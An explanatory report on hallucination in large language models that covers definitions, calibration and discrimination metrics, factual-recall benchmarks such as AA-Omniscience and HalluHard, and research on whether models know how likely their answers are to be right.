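# Hallucination in large language models: what models know about their own knowledge, whether false output is inevitable, and what retrieval changes

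## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by an LLM a hallucination. Readers find these errors hard to spot because an invented detail, such as a date of birth, looks the same as a correct one.

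In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. (A diagram by Kalai and colleagues includes the Production Guild of Great Britain among the candidate answers.) ChatGPT did begin by noting that the letters can have several meanings, but it gave no sign that its expansion was a guess.

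The invented answers also change from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and three wrong dates when asked for his birthday.

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that the documents supplied to the model do not support. Other definitions are wider or narrower. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, count any false information that a model outputs. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers required the error to be confident or plausible, and only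 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish the two, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work.

How many hallucinations a test finds depends on how it defines them. If a model answers "I am not sure, but maybe 1961" and the year is wrong, a test that counts every wrong answer as a hallucination would include this one. Kim and colleagues would not, because "I am not sure" warns the reader.

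They also divide confident errors by how the model responds when someone rewords the question or changes the instructions or settings. If any variation produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark. If no variation produces the right answer or any expression of doubt, they call it a confabulation. On this account, a false answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. But a single right answer is enough to count as a semantic illusion, and for the median one, only 17% of the rewordings gave a right answer with Google's Gemma model and 13% with Meta's Llama, so some of the apparent knowledge may be luck.

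The term "hallucination" is disputed. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency, uses "confabulation" for the whole phenomenon and reports the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" because ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, even when its output is true. Fisher (2024) replies in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that language models can bullshit but don't have to, given suitable guardrails.

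### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

A model's statement is a factuality error if it conflicts with facts about the world, and a faithfulness error if it conflicts with or goes beyond the documents supplied to the model.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate errors of both factuality and faithfulness. The claim that Thomas Edison invented the first practical telephone is a factuality error, and so is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Their example of a faithfulness error is a summary that places the origin of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the source passage places it in the Great Lakes region. They also count disobeyed instructions and internal contradictions as failures of faithfulness. The narrower meaning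 of faithfulness, which compares a statement with the supplied text alone, is the one that matters for retrieval.

Faithfulness is the older concern because, before general-purpose chatbots, language software mostly summarised or translated a given text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) accordingly treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Researchers of that period distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from it. Once people began asking models questions without giving them a source text, errors about the world became the larger part of the subject. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still separates factuality from faithfulness, although *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several overlapping schemes remain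 in use.

A sentence can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summarisation, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that repeats this claim in its summary is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world. If it writes "water is odorless" instead, the summary is true but unfaithful.

This is why retrieval, which means searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model before it answers, affects the two kinds of error differently. A good passage can prevent a factuality error by supplying a fact that the model lacks. But the model can also misreport any passage it is given, and if it faithfully repeats a false one, its answer will be factually wrong. NIST's example of harm involves a faithfulness error, in which an erroneous summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis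 even though the records were accurate.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "She was born in" a model gives 1961 a probability of 50%, 1962 30% and 1963 20%. At T = 1, the software samples from those figures. At T = 0.5, the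 probability of 1961 rises to about 66%, at T = 2 it falls to about 42%, and as T approaches zero the model writes 1961 every time. If the woman was born in 1974, all three years are wrong, so lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable but not correct, and raising it doesn't help either.

Kim and colleagues observed something similar with real questions. When they varied Llama's sampling settings, the responses matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the error labels they assigned to the responses agreed 85% of the time.

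The probabilities come from training, which has two broad parts. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow one another in a very large body of text. The model picks up grammar, facts about the world and some ability to reason in this way. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI points out, and the objective rewards a likely continuation whether or not anyone has verified it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* similarly says that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts.

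A pretrained model completes documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Huang and colleagues describe the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its responses score well with the second model. Both steps change which responses are likely, including "I don't know". A model has no separate mechanism that stops it when a fact is missing, so it produces "I don't know" as it does any other text, when training has made it a probable continuation.

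A model abstains when it declines to answer, either explicitly or by asking for more context. A factual question therefore has three possible outcomes: the model is right, it is wrong, or it abstains. A school test usually records only the first two. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some measure of how likely each answer is to be correct.

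### Calibration and discrimination

Such a measure is called a confidence score. It may be a percentage that the model writes beside its answer or a probability that a researcher computes from the model's output distribution. Two separate properties make a score useful.

Confidence calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster. One could ask merely that the forecaster's average prediction match the overall fraction of rainy days. A stricter requirement looks at each forecast separately: among the days with a forecast of 30%, it should rain on about 30%. Calibration in this stricter sense is what people usually want from a model's stated confidence. (The theorems on why pretraining produces errors rely on a weaker, distributional calibration, which concerns the total probability that a model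 gives to whole sets of texts.)

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For example, a model might give 200 answers, reporting 90% confidence in 100 of them, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

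Now suppose that a second model gives the same 200 answers and reports 65% confidence in each. Since 130 of the 200 answers are right, which is 65%, its calibration error is zero. But because every answer gets the same score, the scores don't help a user decide which answers to withhold.

The second model lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second model's scores are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The first model has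 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 2,800 of them and 4,500 are ties, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

A third model shows the opposite case. It reports 52% for every right answer and 48% for every wrong one.

| Scores on the same 200 answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
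|---|---|---|
| First model: 90% on half (70 right), 60% on half (60 right) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Second model: 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Third model: 52% on right answers, 48% on wrong ones | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The third model has the worst calibration error of the three, but a user could fix it most easily. Anyone with a sample of questions and known answers could discover that 52% means "right" and 48% means "wrong", and relabel the scores. Researchers routinely do this by fitting a curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. Relabelling can't make the second model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer gets the same score. Calibration is therefore easier to repair after training than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, though a curve fitted on one set of questions may not hold on another.

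Both properties matter once wrong answers are penalized. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with a threshold τ: a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstention earns nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is p − τ, which is positive only when p is above τ. At a threshold of 0.85, the first model in the table answers the 100 questions on which it reports 90% confidence. It gains 70 × 0.15 = 10.5 points and loses 30 × 0.85 = 25.5, a net loss of 15 points. The second model abstains throughout and scores zero. The third does the same with its original confidence scores, but once they are relabeled, it answers only the 130 questions it gets right and earns 19.5 points.

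The results of such a policy can be described by its coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the first model withheld its 60% answers, its coverage would fall from 100% to 50%, but its selective risk would fall only from 35% to 30%. When discrimination is weak, withholding answers also removes many right ones, in this case 60 for every 40 wrong answers avoided.

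We therefore have to measure how well real models can tell what they know from what they don't, and this is the first of three questions about hallucination. Several theorems conclude that language models must hallucinate, so the second question is what those theorems assume and how much they prove. The third is how much error remains when a model has documents to answer from.

Abstention connects these three topics. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain, and most of the impossibility results do not show that hallucination is inevitable for a model that may decline to answer. A model that could recognise a failed search could also respond safely by reporting that the documents do not contain the answer. In both cases, the model needs a signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from those it cannot.

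## How often do current models hallucinate when they answer from memory?

Without web search, the leading models of late 2026 incorrectly answer from under 5% to over 20% of hard factual questions. The published "hallucination rate" for the same answers can be several times higher, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Testers choose questions that are difficult for models, so neither figure measures the error rate in everyday use.

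Tests of memory matter even for a chatbot that can search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that a model needs background knowledge, such as what an acronym means, to write a good query. A model that overestimates its knowledge may also fail to search when it should.

### How the tests choose and grade questions

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, which soon became the standard test of recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, on subjects from geography to television. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, evidence also had to support each reference answer, the answer could not change over time, and the question had to be answerable in 2023. OpenAI wanted hard questions because models already scored close to the maximum on older sets. At release,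 GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions with better instructions for the model that grades the answers.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test called FACTS Parametric ("parametric" knowledge is knowledge stored in a model's parameters). Its developers started with questions that had interested many users and kept those that were difficult for models and answerable from Wikipedia. Models have probably trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to recall a fact that was in its training data.

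The most detailed current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, one draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

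A model taking the test gets no documents or tools. It is told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer. The grader puts each response into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain is "not attempted". A reply that the model doesn't know, followed by two possible names, is also "not attempted", even if one of the names is right. Kim and colleagues likewise don't count a clearly hedged guess as a hallucination.

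### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis computes two main figures from these classes, besides accuracy:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the second formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

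A hallucination rate can be confusing because it leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* explained the rate correctly but went on to argue that frontier models were only becoming more sure of themselves while wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gives GPT-5.5 a net score of 20, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so 57 − 20 = 37% of all its responses were wrong. Another 6% were partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is therefore 37 / (37 + 6), or 86%.

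GPT-5.5 gives about two false answers for every three true ones (37 to 57), which is a poor result for a model instructed to admit ignorance. Dividing 86 by 57 would wrongly suggest three false answers for every two true ones.

A user may care most about selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 attempted at least 94% of the questions, so its selective risk was between 37% and 39%.

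The hallucination rate is a reasonable measure of a model's tendency to guess, but a bad way to compare how many falsehoods two models produce. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 100%, although only 10% of its responses are false. A second model knows 10% of the answers, gets half of the rest wrong, and declines the other half. Its rate is 50%, but 45% of its responses are false. Something similar happens on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that did not appear among the leaders in accuracy or net score.

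The net score is also flawed, because a model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

### The latest scores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed old questions that models had mastered and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

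On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

The table compares two of these models with five earlier ones. The evaluators or the press published at least two of the figures in each row, and the others follow from the formulas above. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

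| Model | Version of test | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
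| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Of the questions it attempts, Carbon gets at most 7% wrong, compared with 22% to 24% for Fable 5.1. Carbon would therefore be better for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who checks them all anyway might prefer Fable 5.1.

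Argon had a rate of 4%, but it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. This limit follows from its rate and its net score, which was 46 or less because it was not among the top three. Between 2% and 4% of its responses were wrong.

### Do newer, larger and slower models make fewer errors?

Newer models generally score higher on the test. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best was 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. On the same version of the test, the best score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, when GPT-6 Astra led. The best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% over the same period.

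Some of the gain came from better recall and some from fewer guesses. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at launch was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. Together with its net score, this implies that about 40% of its responses were wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a similar accuracy of 55%, but only 22% of its responses were wrong.

The hallucination rates of OpenAI's models have gone down, up and down again. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. GPT-5.1's rate must have been below about 64%, because its net score was above zero and no model at the time had an accuracy above 39%. The rate then rose to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's. Whether hallucination got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 depends on the measure, because the rate rose while the share of all responses that were wrong fell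 from 49% to 37%. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, so it had fewer occasions to guess, but it guessed on a larger share of them.

Jackson and colleagues found that among models with published parameter counts, accuracy clearly rises with size, but the hallucination rate does not reliably fall. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led in accuracy at the time because of its size, which Elon Musk put at 3 trillion parameters. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 26%, far below that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had similar accuracy.

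Once a model already writes out many intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, longer reasoning has little effect on these short questions. Fable 5.1's accuracy is 67% at the second-highest setting and 68% at the highest. GPT-5.5 went from 56% to 57%, and GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point lower at "xhigh" than at "high". This would be expected if the model either has the fact or doesn't, because reasoning can help it combine facts or rule out an implausible answer but can't supply a missing fact.

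### Long answers and invented references

Most people don't use chatbots to answer quiz questions, and the longer answers they get can contain dozens of factual claims. Even a low error rate per claim gives such an answer a substantial chance of containing an error. If each of 20 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The SimpleQA paper leaves open whether models that improve on short questions also improve on long answers.

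HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests long answers directly. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%. Search lowers these rates considerably, as the section on retrieval explains. Both models are several releases behind the current leaders, so the newest models would probably do better.

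Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. The rate was 79.5% for Claude Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus, and it fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5. This seems to conflict with AA-Omniscience, where larger models don't reliably have lower rates. The difference is probably due to the denominator. AA-Omniscience leaves out correct answers, so knowing more doesn't directly lower a model's rate, whereas on HalluHard a model that knows more has fewer errors to count.

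Reasoning reduced hallucinations overall, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

Models are particularly weak at citing sources. HalluHard checked whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On research questions without search, Opus 4.5 failed the first check 38.6% of the time and the second 83.9% of the time. If both percentages refer to the same set of claims, the model cited a real source that did not support what it said for at least 45% of them, an error readers would miss if they only checked that the source exists.

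For other kinds of fact, the evidence is less systematic. The invented birthday and dissertation title in the previous section concern a person about whom little text exists, and AA-Omniscience has many questions about similarly narrow details, such as the county where a farm in a 1963 court case lay or the version of a software library that introduced a feature. But the test leaves out easy questions, so it can't show how much more often models fail on rare facts than on common ones. Artificial Analysis does break down its results by subject. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

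### How far to trust the figures

Scores depend most on the choice of questions. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models had mastered, most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. If testers keep questions because the models of 2025 failed them, a later model with just as much knowledge but different gaps will score higher on those questions.

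Graders make mistakes, and their rules are not always consistent. Under the original AA-Omniscience instructions, the grader should accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28, and mark "1.5" as wrong for a software version numbered 1.5.0. These rules affect the hallucination rate because an incorrect answer counts as a hallucination but a partially correct one does not. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna.

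Evaluators also publish incorrect figures. In March 2026, an Artificial Analysis page listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The accuracy and net score in the original paper imply a rate of about 49%, so the zero was almost certainly a mistake.

Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions to reduce the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. At the launch of version 1.1, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If models later do much better on the public questions, contamination would be the likely cause. All of the original questions were in English, many from American and British sources, so the results may not hold for other languages.

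Developers' own figures are the hardest to check because outsiders can't rerun internal tests. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal benchmarks and still failed on about one response in six at a low reasoning setting. The 16.7% can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 37% on AA-Omniscience because OpenAI chose the questions for its own test, although both figures count false answers from OpenAI models.

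## Do models know how likely their answers are to be right?

A model's confidence usually predicts better than chance whether its answer is right, but it is often too high. Before post-training, the probabilities a model assigns to its answers often match its accuracy closely. Post-training tends to make it overconfident, and the percentages that models write beside their answers are also mostly too high. Much of the useful information in these confidence scores seems to come from recognising hard questions, which another model can do about as well. Only a small part reflects what that particular model has learned.

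### The 2022 experiments

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions, such as who was the first president of the United States, with a letter beside each option. The model answers with one letter, so the probability it gives each letter shows its confidence in that option. For the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, even on logic problems that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

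The letters matter because they give each answer only one form. Without them, a model might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither probability alone would measure its confidence in the answer.

Listing the options also makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. This is a bad sign for abstention, because declining to guess similarly requires a model to reject every candidate answer.

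Kadavath and colleagues next had the models answer freely and judge their own answers. The prompt repeats the question, adds the answer and asks whether it is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". Without examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the rest. The examples mainly corrected the level of the scores and did less to help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

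The models also judged an answer more accurately when shown five of their own attempts at the question, though this helped less with code and mathematics. (Other methods directly measure the agreement between repeated answers.) Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, probably because a larger model's mistakes are more plausible.

Researchers still use P(True) as a baseline. Terven and colleagues computed it for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and used 500 trivia questions to convert the scores into probabilities. Their system released an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. Across both thresholds, it released 20.2% of the answers to new questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The automatic grader rejects some valid answers, so the true error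 rate may be lower. On a different dataset, NQ-Open, the system scored worse than if it had never answered.

### Predicting success before answering

A model needs a proposed answer to estimate P(True), but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the model should learn to predict about 67%. They added an output to the model for this estimate and trained the whole model on the results.

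Under this target, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked a number at random would be right about 75% of the time.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. For other tasks, the table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The right-hand column is for a version also trained on arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

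| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance on every task, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of question. The version trained only on trivia gave low scores to almost everything on LAMBADA. On GSM8K it was mostly underconfident, and training on more tasks made it overconfident. A developer therefore can't assume that a score of 80% means the same thing on a new kind of question.

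P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training questions came without documents. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more.

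A system that searches for documents needs a score that rises only when the documents help. Kadavath and colleagues tested something similar by adding hints to mathematics problems and measuring P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. Correct hints raised P(IK), and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. Incorrect hints also raised it, though by less, so a high P(IK) does not show that a source is reliable.

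### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, which they attributed to this training concentrating probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. If the model gave two options probabilities of 99% and 1%, this correction would change them to about 86% and 14%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix.

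OpenAI found a similar effect in GPT-4. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, a summary of the company's measurements, reports that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also states that post-training improved the model's factuality, so a model can become more truthful and less well calibrated at the same time.

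Calibration also varies greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why pretraining produces calibration and later training can break it. To measure a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, they sample 50 responses to each question and group those that mean the same thing. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

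Suppose that a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. If we simplify by treating all other answers as one, its average training loss as a function of its confidence q is:

Loss = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.7 the loss is about 0.696, and at q = 0.6 it falls to its minimum of about 0.673. The model would therefore reduce its training loss by lowering its confidence to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

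The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a mathematics problem that takes several steps. The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward rather than minimising this loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly, including very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The pretrained version of Mistral-7B and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained on people's preferences between responses.

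Pretrained models instead became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples had a different answer.

### Confidence stated in words

People who use a chatbot can't usually see its probabilities or sample 50 answers, but they can ask how confident it is. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this process formally. Given a question x, the model writes its reasoning r, an answer a and then a confidence c, sampled from the distribution π(c | x, r, a). This stated confidence is ordinary generated text, so it may not match the probability the model gives to its answer.

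Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that this training makes models systematically overconfident. Even after training that rewards calibration, the confidence percentages that models write cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, which limits how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper proposes CREDO, which doesn't sample the confidence as text, so training can adjust it directly.

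Some results with written percentages are better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers after calibration training, with no loss of accuracy. The paper proposes that the pretrained model already has a signal of its uncertainty and that training helps it put that signal into words more accurately. If so, developers could make stated confidence much more useful without teaching the model any new facts.

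A model's confidence also depends on when it is asked. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. These are modern counterparts of P(IK) and P(True). Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before, even though they had more to go on by then.

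Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

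They then gave the models a financial reason to be careful. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, gaining $1 for each task it accepted and completed successfully and losing $1 for each it accepted and failed. It could solve half the tasks on average, so accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. Even after seeing its earlier failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

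Some models learned to decline more work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was soon accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose, although it got no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

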